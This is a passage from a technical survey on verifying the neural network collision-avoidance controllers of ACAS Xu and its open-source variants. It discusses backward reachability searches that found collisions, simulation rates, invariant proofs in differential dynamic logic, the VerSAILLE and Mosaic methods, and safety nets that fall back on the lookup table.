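So the process never proves the original system safe. Suppose a network gives a dangerous advisory only in a strip 20 ft wide, and the centres of all the 250-ft cells miss that strip. The rounded controller never gives that advisory and may pass the proof, but the original controller can still cause a collision. The proof would apply only to an aircraft flying with the rounding layer installed.

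The two vertical cases also omit an intruder that first descends to the ownship's altitude and comes within 500 ft horizontally several seconds later. In one case, $\tau$ is 0 during the entire encounter, and in the other, the collision happens at the moment $\tau$ reaches 0. The search considers only encounters that begin beyond 60,760 ft, whereas the HorizontalCAS proof includes intruders that start anywhere on its grid with 80 seconds left.

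### Collisions in under a minute

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for the full range of speeds, with a coarse grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. That takes 4 squares of positions, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 advisories and 2 vertical cases:

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200 \text{ pieces}.$$

The search usually found a path within a minute, and replaying such paths without rounding produced real collisions. The paper prints four traces in full, two from this first attempt and two from later searches over narrower speed ranges. The values in the second-to-last column below are derived from the starting states, assuming that neither aircraft turns.

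| Encounter | Ownship / intruder speed (ft/s) | Altitude | Distance without any turns (ft) | Distance at the end of the trace (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: turn at the edge of range | 140.4 / 1,113.2 | same | about 490 at the closest point | 309.3 |
| B: turn into the intruder's path | 114.3 / 1,100.3 | same | about 4,260 at the closest point | 253.5 |
| C: fast ownship | 964.1 / 1,198.4 | $\tau$ = 75 at the start | about 56,000 when $\tau$ = 0 | 498.5 |
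| D: slower intruder | 110.8 / 390.1 | same | about 75 at the closest point | 470.9 |

In encounter A, the controller advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. The ownship turns right through 102 degrees until it is flying almost along the intruder's path, and the intruder overtakes it. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer sensor range might prevent this by allowing an earlier turn. But the ownship already has enough time, and it ends up near the intruder's path because its turn is mostly weak. A continuous strong turn in either direction, starting from the same decision, would have kept it more than 2,500 ft from that path.

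Encounter B concerned Bak and Tran most. The intruder is far behind, and the ownship has already cleared its path. If the controller did nothing, the aircraft would pass about 4,260 ft apart. Instead, the controller advises a weak right turn when the intruder is still 54,540 ft away, and over the next 54 seconds the turn carries the ownship back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran propose a "do not turn" advisory as a possible remedy for encounter A, and it might help here too. The existing COC leaves a pilot free to manoeuvre, although in the model it means flying straight.

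The controller also causes the collision in encounter C, the one in which ten networks run. Without any turns, the aircraft would pass each other after about 39 seconds, while still separated in altitude. The long right turn keeps them close together until that separation is gone. Bak and Tran thought, based on the plot, that ending the turn a few seconds earlier would have avoided the collision, and the trace supports this. If the ownship had flown straight from decision 69, when the advice changed to SR, the aircraft would have been about 830 ft apart when $\tau$ reached 0.

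In encounter D, the advice switches from weak left to strong right just as $\theta$ jumps, with the intruder 4,852 ft behind. Continuing the weak left turn would have left about 700 ft between the aircraft at the closest point, so the reversal caused the collision. It is less certain that the jump in $\theta$ caused the reversal, because $\theta$ jumps in all four traces but the advice changes at the same decision only in this one.

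### Where the rounded system passes

Many of the unsafe encounters had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and a finer grid of 250 ft and 50 ft/s. This search proved the rounded system safe. It covered $16 \times 4 \times 24 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2$, or about 3.7 million, pieces. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the slowest piece took 63 seconds.

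The proof failed when the range was extended down to 950 ft/s. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was still safe at equal altitude, but the search found paths to a collision with $\tau$ counting down. Refining the grid then led to encounter C, a collision in the original system. Limiting the intruder's speed instead of the ownship's didn't help either, as encounter D shows.

The proof for the fast ownship has a weakness that the collisions do not share. Bak and Tran check the distance only once per second, which is enough to confirm an NMAC but not to rule one out. Two aircraft approaching at 2,400 ft/s can cross the whole collision circle in 0.42 seconds. To cover the time between checks at that speed, the search would have to start from a larger circle with a radius of about

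$$\sqrt{500^2 + 1200^2} = 1{,}300 \text{ ft}.$$

At the much lower speeds of HorizontalCAS, a radius of about 536 ft would be enough. Bak and Tran also ran their method at those speeds and proved all 38,400 pieces safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors. That is at most 2.2 CPU-hours, about a hundredth of what the forward search through cells needed for smaller networks. The two proofs cover different things, though, because the forward search analysed the networks without rounding and kept going after $\tau$ reached 0.

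Numerical errors are also still possible, even though the search uses the networks only by running them, because it computes the inverse matrices and decides which cells overlap a set in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### What random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran compared the search with simulation under the same ideal assumptions. For each vertical case, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. The encounters started just outside sensor range, with speeds and angles drawn at random from their full ranges.

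At equal altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, so simulation alone would have shown that the system is unsafe. With $\tau$ counting down, a collision also requires the right random starting value of $\tau$, so the average was 0.07 per batch, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs. A single batch would have contained no collisions about 93% of the time.

The paper describes the typical collision at equal altitude as one with a slow intruder and a fast ownship, but its own averages show the reverse: 997.8 ft/s for the intruder and 133.4 ft/s for the ownship. The backward search found collisions well outside this pattern:

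| | Most extreme collision in simulation | Found by backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, equal altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, equal altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, $\tau$ counting down | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

The first simulation figure is doubtful. The paper gives a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s for the intruder's speed. Speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s with a mean of 997.8 can't have a standard deviation above 119, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

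The batches also show roughly how much the controller helps. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass within 500 ft in about 0.26% of these encounters, whatever their speeds, because only that share of bearings puts them on a close enough course. That is 3,850 encounters per batch. Checking once per second would detect roughly 3,000 of them. With the controller, 17 remain. Under ideal conditions and with this artificial mix of traffic, the controller prevents more than 99% of collisions.

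The remaining risk is concentrated where the ownship is slow. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations for each of several settings at equal altitude. Across all speeds, 0.0008% of simulations ended in a collision. That is 8 per million, close to the earlier rate of 11 per million. (The caption gives these numbers as collisions per million, but only the "%" in the column heading fits the earlier results.) With the speeds fixed at 133 ft/s for the ownship and 1,194 ft/s for the intruder, the rate was 0.069%, about 86 times higher. Compared with the 0.26% for straight flight, the controller prevents at most about three quarters of the collisions at these speeds.

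### How much weight "unsafe" can bear

The simulations assume perfect sensors, an ownship that responds immediately and an intruder that never turns. These ideal assumptions weaken a proof of safety but strengthen a refutation, because sensor noise or a slow pilot cannot have caused the collisions. Bak and Tran make this point about the earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues, where sensor errors and the controller's faults could both have contributed to the collisions.

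When Sheikhi and Bak let the intruder make a constant turn, the collision rate over all speeds rose from 8 per million to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn. The benchmark also includes proposed tests with position errors of 100 ft, imprecise turn rates and delays of up to a quarter of a second, but no results for them.

Some of the collisions may have little relevance to real traffic, because the search allows any combination of speeds within the training ranges. In encounters A and B, the intruder flies at about 750 mph, near the speed of sound at sea level, while the ownship flies at less than 100 mph. Encounter D is probably the most worrying of the four because its speeds are much more ordinary, at 76 mph for the ownship and 266 mph for the intruder. The result for encounter C is the least certain, because its margin is only 1.5 ft and the simulation's $\tau$ values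 probably contain an error. That error doesn't affect the other three encounters, in which the aircraft are at equal altitude.

The result also applies only to the prototype. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the versions of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft issue vertical as well as horizontal advisories, so a climb or descent might prevent a collision that turns alone would not. Bak and Tran also did not test the original table, so their result does not show that compressing it introduced the fault. Running the table through the same four encounters would show whether it makes the same mistakes.

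Engineers usually judge collision avoidance systems by simulating a large set of encounters and computing a *risk ratio*, the number of NMACs with the system divided by the number without it. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in an NMAC without the system. If the system fails to prevent 100 of these and causes 25 new ones, the ratio is 125/1,000, an eightfold reduction in risk. Katz and colleagues report a reduction of about this size for TCAS when one of the two aircraft carries it.

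By this measure, a system can be well worth having even if it sometimes causes a collision. Bak and Tran see encounter B as an example of the danger in such a measure, because the total hides collisions that the system caused. Both views are reasonable, since a risk ratio can justify installing a system even when its designers should still fix the fault seen in encounter B. Reporting induced collisions separately from unresolved ones would make such faults visible.

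### Ten safe encounters and four collisions

These collisions are consistent with the ten encounters that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported as safe in 2021. Each "safe" verdict covers only a small region of starting states, while an "unsafe" verdict requires just one collision anywhere in the full range. None of the four collisions falls inside one of the ten regions.

The intruder is at least 3.5 times as fast as the ownship in the three equal-altitude collisions, but never more than three times as fast in the ten safe encounters. Encounter C has a speed ratio within the range of the safe encounters, but it depends on networks for $\tau$ above 0, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran only the five networks for equal altitude. They also used a two-second control period, so the two studies could reach different verdicts even from identical starting states.

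The two studies nearly overlap in one case, the "right isosceles" encounter. Both aircraft fly at about 1,145 ft/s, which puts the ownship's speed inside the range of Bak and Tran's proof. Both studies report safety in this case, although one rounds the state and the other uses the longer control period.

For VerticalCAS, too, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that earlier work had both proved and disproved the correctness of the networks in special cases.

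### Work since 2022

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published another analysis of the closed loop over the full range of speeds. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* lists this task as the last and hardest of its eight benchmarks and describes it as out of reach for the verification tools of 2023. It acknowledges that rounding scales better but warns that it may not suit controllers with more inputs. Each additional input multiplies the number of grid cells.

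In *CAREER*, a summary of a project that began in August 2023, Bak again combines rounding with running the network on many inputs at once. He also plans to replace star sets with linear constraint decision diagrams, which store a set as a branching series of yes-or-no tests on linear inequalities. These diagrams can represent sets with dents or holes, so in the example with nine cells, the search could remove the cell that does not match and continue with a single set. The summary leaves open how to keep the diagrams small. For example, the simplest reduction method leaves three inequalities in the diagram for the union of the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 3 to 5, which needs only two. The project has $550,000 in funding over five years, according to Stony Brook University's *Stanley Bak Becomes the CS Department’s Third 2023 CAREER Awardee* (2023).

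Other researchers still often choose the simpler open-source system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a study on certifying neural networks, uses the 40 HorizontalCAS networks and holds both aircraft's speeds constant. This leaves out the differences in speed that produced most of the collisions in Bak and Tran's simulations.

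## Proving safety for unlimited time with invariants

Forward and backward searches follow encounters second by second, so they must deal with every branch that the advisories create. An *invariant* makes this unnecessary. It is a condition $I(s,p)$ on the aircraft state $s$ and the previous advisory $p$ that meets three requirements:

1. It holds at the start of every permitted encounter.
2. It rules out an NMAC.
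3. If it holds and the network for $p$ issues advisory $a$, then it holds for $a$ throughout the next second, whatever motion the model allows.

If the condition holds now, it holds a second later and, by the same argument, at every later time. The verifier checks each network only once and doesn't have to compute any trajectories.

The controller on the line shows why the previous advisory belongs in the condition. Its invariant after the first move is $x \ge 1$ if the previous advisory was R and $x \le -1$ if it was L. A condition on position alone, $|x| \ge 1$, would fail because it would also include the state where $x = 1.2$ and the previous advisory was L, from which the network for a previous L would send the ownship back towards the intruder.

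The grid search by Julian and Kochenderfer also ends with an invariant, because the set of reachable pairs meets all three requirements once it stops changing. The search computes this set cell by cell, for one choice of assumptions. The alternative is to derive the invariant as a formula from the equations of motion, without a grid.

### Which climb rates are safe?

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) derived such formulas for the version of ACAS X that advises climbs and descents. In their simplest model, the pilot responds immediately, the aircraft approach each other horizontally at constant speed, and the intruder's vertical speed is constant. The advisory CL1500 means "climb at least 1,500 ft per minute", or 25 ft/s. The pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of gravitational acceleration (8.05 ft/s²) or more until the climb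 rate $v$ reaches 25 ft/s, then keeps it at or above that rate.

Suppose the intruder is flying level, $h$ feet above the ownship, and the aircraft will lose horizontal separation in $\tau$ seconds. Many flight paths comply with CL1500, but if the lowest one clears the intruder from above, so do all the others. On the lowest path, the pilot accelerates at exactly 8.05 ft/s² and then holds 25 ft/s. While getting up to speed, the ownship falls $(25-v)^2/(2 \times 8.05)$ feet behind an aircraft that climbs at 25 ft/s from the start. If it gets up to speed within $\tau$ seconds, CL1500 is safe when

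$$25\,\tau - \frac{(25-v)^2}{16.1} \;\ge\; h + 100.$$

With the intruder 50 ft above and 10 seconds left, this becomes $(25-v)^2 \le 1{,}610$, or $v \ge -15.1$ ft/s. The ownship can be descending at 900 ft per minute and still pass safely above the intruder. If it is climbing faster than 25 ft/s, the squared term disappears, because the lowest permitted path is then a steady climb at 25 ft/s.

To see that following the advisory preserves the condition, let $m$ be the left side minus the right side. As time passes, $\tau$ falls by 1 per second and $h$ falls at the rate $v$, so

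$$\dot m = -25 + \frac{(25-v)\,\dot v}{8.05} + v = (25-v)\left(\frac{\dot v}{8.05} - 1\right).$$

While $v$ is below 25, the acceleration $\dot v$ is at least 8.05, so neither factor of $\dot m$ is negative and $m$ cannot decrease. Once $v$ reaches 25, $\dot m$ is $v - 25$, which is also not negative. The ownship is therefore at least 100 ft above the intruder when they lose horizontal separation, and it keeps climbing afterward.

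The same calculation works for other advisories. DES1500 is the matching descent, and an S in front marks a strengthened advisory, which requires a third of gravity instead of a quarter. With the intruder 50 ft above, the safe climb rates are:

| Advisory | 10 seconds left | 5 seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| CL1500 | at least −15.1 ft/s | none |
| DES1500 | at most 31.7 ft/s | at most 9.7 ft/s |
| SDES1500 | at most 40.5 ft/s | at most 15.1 ft/s |
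| SCL2500 | at least −34.0 ft/s | at least 6.3 ft/s |

The previous advisory also limits which advisories the controller can issue next. In the vertical system that Julian and colleagues studied in 2019, a strengthened advisory cannot directly follow COC. Suppose the ownship is climbing at 12 ft/s with 5 seconds left. The controller can safely issue SDES1500 if the previous advisory was CL1500, but if it was COC, none of the permitted advisories is safe on its own.

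### Advice that is safe only if corrected

The second case can still be made safe. If the pilot follows DES1500 for all 5 seconds, the aircraft are only 90 ft apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. If the controller strengthens the advisory to SDES1500 after one second, they are 103 ft apart. Jeannin and colleagues call an advisory *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can make it safe.

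They introduced this notion after ACAS X engineers objected to the first analysis, which required every advisory to be safe if followed forever. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary, to avoid disturbing pilots. The engineers therefore considered many of the reported counterexamples false alarms.

Pilot delay affects the results much more. The ACAS X specification allows the pilot up to five seconds to respond to CL1500. Jeannin and colleagues let the pilot accelerate in the wrong direction meanwhile, typically at up to 0.5 g. In the 10-second example, the ownship would then already have to be climbing at about 65 ft/s for CL1500 to be safe, whereas with an immediate response it could be descending at 15 ft/s.

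### A machine-checked proof for the regions

Jeannin and colleagues wrote their model in *differential dynamic logic* (dL), a language for proving statements about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Its programs use a few building blocks:

- $x := *$ gives $x$ any value.
- $?Q$ lets a run continue only if $Q$ is true.
- $\alpha \cup \beta$ runs either program, and $\alpha;\beta$ runs one after the other.
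- $\{x' = f \,\&\, Q\}$ follows a differential equation for any length of time during which $Q$ stays true.
- $\alpha^*$ repeats a program any number of times.

The formula $[\alpha]\,\phi$ means that $\phi$ is true after every possible run of $\alpha$. With $L$ for "the current advisory is safe in this state", the main theorem has the form

$$L \rightarrow \big[\big((?\text{true} \cup (\text{new advisory};\, ?L));\; a := *;\; \{r'=-r_v,\, h'=-v,\, v'=a \,\&\, C\}\big)^*\big]\ \text{no NMAC}.$$

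In each round of the loop, the system keeps its advisory or chooses a new one that satisfies $L$. The pilot then picks any acceleration $a$ that complies with the advisory (condition $C$), and the horizontal distance $r$ between the aircraft shrinks at the rate $r_v$. Because the loop can repeat any number of times, the theorem has no time limit. Jeannin and colleagues proved it in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof.

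$L$ has an implicit and an explicit version. The implicit version requires the intruder to stay outside the NMAC cylinder at every moment of the lowest permitted flight path. This is easy to understand but slow to check, because it covers every moment. The explicit version replaces it with inequalities for different stages of the encounter, including the climb condition above. KeYmaera X confirmed that the two versions are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) returns to these formulas and treats the step from the implicit version to the explicit one as a refinement that needs its own proof.

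The theorem applies to any controller that respects $L$, so we still have to check whether a particular controller does. Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with the advice from a core part of ACAS X and found that some of the advice conflicted with the regions, even though that system used its original table, not a neural network.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later restated the models as games, in which several participants make independent decisions. Games suit safeable advisories, where the system must find a good next advisory whatever the pilot has done.

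### Straight edges for a network verifier

The explicit conditions contain squares, while Reluplex accepts only linear inequalities. In 2019, Julian and colleagues therefore approximated the safeable regions with straight edges and checked nine networks with 270 ReLUs each, one for every previous advisory. They proceeded as follows:

1. **Remove the unknown closing speed.** The networks receive $\tau$ but not the horizontal closing speed, which determines how long the aircraft stay close together. The analysis assumes the worst case, in which they never separate horizontally again.
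2. **Divide the climb rates** into 100 ranges of 2 ft/s, and use the least favourable rate in each.
3. **Replace the curved boundaries** by line segments, placed so that the unsafe region can only grow.
4. **Cut the region into slices**, and ask Reluplex whether the network issues an unsafeable advisory in any slice where a safeable one exists.

If Reluplex finds no counterexamples and the encounter starts in a state with a safeable advisory, the controller always has a safe option and always takes it. But in 11 hours on nine parallel threads, the check found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries (9.4%). About two thirds of them involved COC. The approximation apparently did not cause the counterexamples. In a separate test with COC as the previous advisory, Julian and colleagues found 1,476 counterexamples every time, even when they varied the length of the line segments from 0.125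 to 2 seconds or shrank the unsafe region instead of enlarging it.

Some of the counterexamples show real faults, such as advising COC when a collision is imminent. Many others arise because the requirement is too strict. In the example with the intruder 50 ft above, CL1500 and DES1500 are both safe for a wide range of climb rates when 10 seconds are left, so the network can switch between them anywhere in that range. With about 6.2 seconds left, the range has shrunk to a single rate, 16.1 ft/s. To satisfy the condition after COC, the network would have to switch at exactly this rate, but a network that only approximates a table will almost always miss it slightly.

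The safeable regions have the same problem. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only *safeable2* states, in which at least two advisories are safeable. This gives the network some room to switch, but they had not yet shown that the weaker condition still guarantees safety.

*A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* also limits where it checks the network. It first computes the critical states, in which the controller's choice determines whether the aircraft will stay safe, and checks the network only in those states.

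### VerSAILLE: from a proof to a question about the network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) connects the dL proofs to neural networks without losing the exact conditions. Its VerSAILLE method turns a proof about a family of controllers into a property to check on one network, and its Mosaic method checks that property.

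A simpler example comes from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. A car at position $p > 0$ must never reach 0. At least every $T$ seconds, its controller chooses a velocity $v$, which takes effect at once. VerSAILLE then works in four steps:

1. **Start with a proved family of controllers.** Here a controller may choose any $v$ with $p + Tv > 0$. A dL proof shows that the car then stays at positive positions forever, with $p > 0$ as the invariant.
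2. **Extract a test for a single decision.** A method called ModelPlex derives a formula from the proved program. It is true when the program could have made the decision, so here it requires $p + Tv > 0$ for the new velocity.
3. **Ask for a violation.** A network verifier looks for a position where the invariant holds but the network's output fails the test.
4. **Transfer the proof.** If there is no such position, everything the network does within the invariant is something the proved family allows. The network therefore inherits the guarantee.

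With $T = 1$, a network that outputs $v = -p/2$ passes, because $p - p/2$ is positive. One that outputs $v = -2p$ fails, because the car would end up at $-p$. The verifier does not have to calculate the car's motion, because the dL proof already accounts for it.

For aircraft, the invariant is that the previous advisory is still safe. The verifier checks whether the network for that advisory can replace it with an unsafe one. Keeping the previous advisory always passes this check, so a violation means the network replaced a safe advisory with one that is not safe on its own. Each network needs only one such check.

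VerSAILLE can also restrict the invariant to the range of inputs on which the designers trained the network. The proof then does not cover what happens once an encounter leaves that range.

### Mosaic: answering questions with curved boundaries

The resulting questions contain squares and many combinations of "and" and "or", which ordinary network verifiers do not accept. The vertical system's questions contain up to 112 different inequalities. Mosaic breaks each question into simpler ones:

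1. **Enclose the curves between straight lines.** In the climb condition, let $u = 25 - v$ lie between 0 and 40. Then $u^2$ lies between $40u - 400$ and $40u$. Using one bound or the other moves the boundary of the safe region by 24.8 ft, so the linear version decides every state except those in a strip 24.8 ft high.
2. **Divide the inputs into tiles.** Each tile has straight edges and a list of all outputs that would be unsafe there. The verifier then analyses the network once per tile. Listing every combination of input and output conditions separately would make it analyse the same inputs repeatedly.
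3. **Search each tile.** The tool nnenum finds every region of inputs that leads to an unsafe output under the linear version. Within one such region, the network is a single linear function.
4. **Check the exact condition.** A solver for polynomial inequalities looks for a true violation in each region. It needs variables only for the network's few inputs, because the linear function replaces all 270 ReLUs.

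The last step removes false alarms caused by the approximation. Teuber and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete, but completeness applies only to the question about the network, so Mosaic can still report a violation that never leads to a collision.

For the network that follows SDES2500, the logical structure of the question allows up to 39 trillion combinations of linear inequalities. Mosaic's division into tiles reduced these to about 19,000 queries.

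### Two vertical networks pass and six fail

Teuber and colleagues applied their implementation to vertical networks of the same size, with six hidden layers of 45 units. They used the simplest of Jeannin and colleagues' models, in which the pilot responds immediately and each advisory must be safe on its own. The intruder flies level, up to 8,000 ft above or below the ownship, whose vertical speed is at most 100 ft/s. The time to loss of horizontal separation is between 6 and 40 seconds. DNC and DND stand for "do not climb" and "do not descend".

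| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | safe | 0.35 | – |
| DND | safe | 0.28 | – |
| DES1500 | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| CL1500 | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| SDES1500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| SCL1500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| SDES2500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| SCL2500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The eight checks took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor. Most of that time went into listing every counterexample region, since the first one appeared within 1.4 hours for each network that failed. The number of regions does not measure how much of the state space is unsafe, because a region can be very small. For DNC, the linear approximation alone produced false alarms, so the proof needed the exact check in the last step.

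In one counterexample, the previous advisory is CL1500 and the network switches to SDES1500. The ownship reverses direction and has an NMAC six seconds later. It would have avoided the NMAC by continuing to climb.

The two "safe" results do not prove that the closed loop is safe. The network used after DNC may issue DES1500. That advisory is safe if the pilot keeps following it, but a second later the network for DES1500 takes over, and that network failed the safety check. Proving the whole loop safe would require all nine networks to pass.

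Another gap is that the checks ignore COC as an output, and the results include no network for COC as the previous advisory. The simplest model by Jeannin and colleagues excludes COC because COC places no limits on the pilot. Their model with pilot delay allows COC if some other advisory will still be safe after the delay, so a stricter check is possible. Such a check could well find more violations, since COC accounted for most of the counterexamples in 2019.

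The proofs also depend on the intruder flying level. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for DNC and DND. Because $\tau$ stops at 6 seconds, the check as described also does not cover changes of advice in the last 6 seconds.

### What a failed check means

The six failures do not prove that the closed loop is unsafe either. The condition treats each advisory as if the pilot will follow it for the rest of the encounter, but the controller may correct a bad advisory a second later. The aircraft may also never reach any of the states in a counterexample region with that previous advisory, as happened with the controller on the line.

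Julian and Kochenderfer could prove a vertical system safe with a grid partly because they used smaller networks and followed only states that can arise from their starting set. The invariant covers every state in which the previous advisory is still safe, whether or not an encounter can reach it. To confirm a fault in the loop, one could simulate encounters from the permitted starting states and check whether any enters a counterexample region.

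The method also requires a good invariant. For the vertical system, Teuber and colleagues reused one that specialists had developed with considerable work. Other researchers train a second neural network to serve as the invariant, but according to Teuber and colleagues, comparable methods had not handled controllers with more than 30 units.

### Comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues compared their method with closed-loop tools on cruise control, not on aircraft. A single network keeps a car from hitting the one ahead, without advisories or switching. Their tool took 124 seconds to prove that a retrained network with 256 ReLUs is safe for unlimited time, except at very small distances between the cars. NNV took 711 seconds to show safety for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no verdict even for that small part.

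The difference is large, but the tools had different tasks. The closed-loop tools had to work out the car's motion, whereas the new method started from a proof about it. Teuber and colleagues also tried to use NNV to show that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV does not support curved boundaries, so they had to leave out states near the edge, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" even the original network, which was known to cause crashes.

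Newer work has applied these methods mostly to other vehicles. Prebet and colleagues used VerSAILLE and Mosaic for a car with variable reaction time and braking force on a single-lane highway. They found many unsafe decisions in two trained networks. They also found that the training simulator did not match the written specification, so the networks had learned to drive under different rules from those in the proof.

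The goal in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) was also a guarantee without a time limit, because a gliding drone can stay in the air indefinitely. CORA does not support unlimited time, and Marabou, a verifier for single networks, does not support differential equations. The paper instead addresses two simpler questions, one that leaves out the drone's full motion and one with a time limit.

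### The 45-network horizontal system

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an invariant proof for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. For the full range of speeds, such a proof is impossible, because Bak and Tran found permitted encounters that end in a collision.

An invariant might still exist for a narrower range, such as the fast ownships for which Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe. Someone would first have to derive safe regions for turns at different speeds. Mosaic handles only polynomial conditions, but turning paths involve sines and cosines, and the networks take angles as inputs. The regions would also have to allow for later corrections, because a turn that is unsafe if held forever may still be good advice for the next ten seconds.

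## Changing the controller so that it can be verified

When a proof fails, the designers can change the controller as well as the analysis. They can make it alert earlier or reverse its advice less often, or override the network wherever it might disagree with the original table. They can also round the network's inputs in flight, so that checking finitely many cases covers everything the network will do.

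### Forbidding a second reversal

VerticalCAS failed the grid search when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, because the system could keep reversing its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer removed this failure with an *online cost*, a penalty that the controller adds to an advisory at run time, after the network has computed its scores. In their analysis, the penalty prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once. If the network selects a second reversal, the controller repeats the previous advisory.

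For example, the system may advise a descent while the pilot, still following older advice, climbs above the intruder. The system then reverses its advisory to a climb. When the pilot begins the outdated descent, the network would reverse again, but the ban keeps the climb advisory in force. Three seconds later, every advisory the pilot might still be following is a climb.

Banning a second reversal requires no retraining. The analysis must record whether a reversal has already happened, which at most doubles the number of cases, but it can reuse the verifier's results for the networks. When the ban applies, it replaces one alert with another, so it adds no alerts at that decision, but Julian and Kochenderfer don't report alert counts for whole encounters. The ban could do harm if a second reversal were the right response, for example to an intruder that changes its climb rate twice. Their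 proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the intruder always flies level.

For HorizontalCAS with position errors of up to 5%, they suggest the same kind of online cost or a heavier penalty for reversals in the MDP, but they report no test of either. Banning reversals would stop the endless switching, but it could also hold the ownship in a turn that began with a wrong position estimate.

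### Alerting earlier

The horizontal proof also failed when the aircraft's turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer changed the table itself by lowering the penalty for alerts in the MDP, then trained new networks on it.

As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 1 for an NMAC and 0.005 for an alert, and that in some state the risk of an NMAC is 0.5% if the ownship flies straight and 0.1% if it turns. The average penalty is then 0.005 for flying straight and 0.006 for turning, so the best advisory is COC. If the designers lower the alert penalty to 0.003, the average penalty for turning falls to 0.004, and turning becomes the best advisory. The regions where the system alerts therefore grow, and turns begin while the intruder is further away.

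The new networks kept the aircraft apart when every turn rate could vary by 0.2 degrees per second in either direction. That is still much less than the MDP allows, since its intruder may turn at up to 1 degree per second and its ownship at up to 1.5 under COC. Julian and Kochenderfer report that the new system alerts more often but not by how much, so it is hard to judge whether the extra margin is worth the extra alerts. Running both versions on the same simulated encounters would show the difference in alert frequency.

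This change also takes more computing time to verify than an online cost. Training 40 networks at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, and the verifier then has to analyse all of them again, which took 227 CPU-hours for the first set.

### Falling back on the table

A *safety net* corrects the network's mistakes in copying the policy without changing the policy itself. It stores the table's entries for the regions where the network has not been shown to agree with the table. At each decision, the controller uses the table entry if the current state lies in one of these regions, and otherwise runs the network.

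Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), with Clavière among them, designed such a system for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They find the regions as follows:

1. **Divide the inputs into boxes** whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
2. **List the table's advisories** at the corners of each box.
3. **List the network's possible advisories** anywhere in the box, using a verifier.
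4. **Compare the lists.** If every advisory on the network's list is also on the table's, the network may handle the box. If not, the box goes into the safety net.

For example, if the table gives WL at six corners of a box and SL at the other two, the network may output WL or SL anywhere in the box, but not COC.

With $\tau = 0$ and the speeds fixed at 438 ft/s for the ownship and 414 ft/s for the intruder, DeepPoly checked all 304,000 boxes in about 15 minutes but left some undecided. Reluplex and another exact solver, Planet, then took between 48 and 63 hours to check those, depending on the network design. Damour and colleagues estimate that the whole input space contains about 36.8 billion boxes. At the same average time per box, the fastest of their checks would take more than 600 years on the same computer. They argue that the fixed speeds are the worst case most of the time, because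 slower aircraft receive similar advice. That is a reason to expect agreement at other speeds but doesn't prove it.

### The open-source safety nets of 2026

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They didn't need a verifier because they ran each network at every grid point of its table, and they stored the points where the network and the table disagreed. In flight, the controller rounds the state to the nearest grid point before it checks the stored entries or runs the network.

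They also trained the networks to reproduce only the table's best advisory instead of all the scores. For small networks, this cut the typical share of points that the safety net had to store by at least a factor of ten. They trained each network five times and kept the best result.

| | ACAS Xu, horizontal (2021) | HorizontalCAS (2026) | VerticalCAS (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the check | $\tau = 0$, one pair of speeds | all 40 networks | all 9 networks |
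| Checked | 304,000 boxes | 2.15 million points | 36.5 million points |
| Agreement between network and table | 95.4–95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 122–218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for stored table entries | 39–162 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory | – | 20 µs | 46 µs |

One MiB is about 1.05 MB. The times are for an ordinary workstation processor, not for avionics. The system has one second for each decision, so even a processor a thousand times slower would be fast enough.

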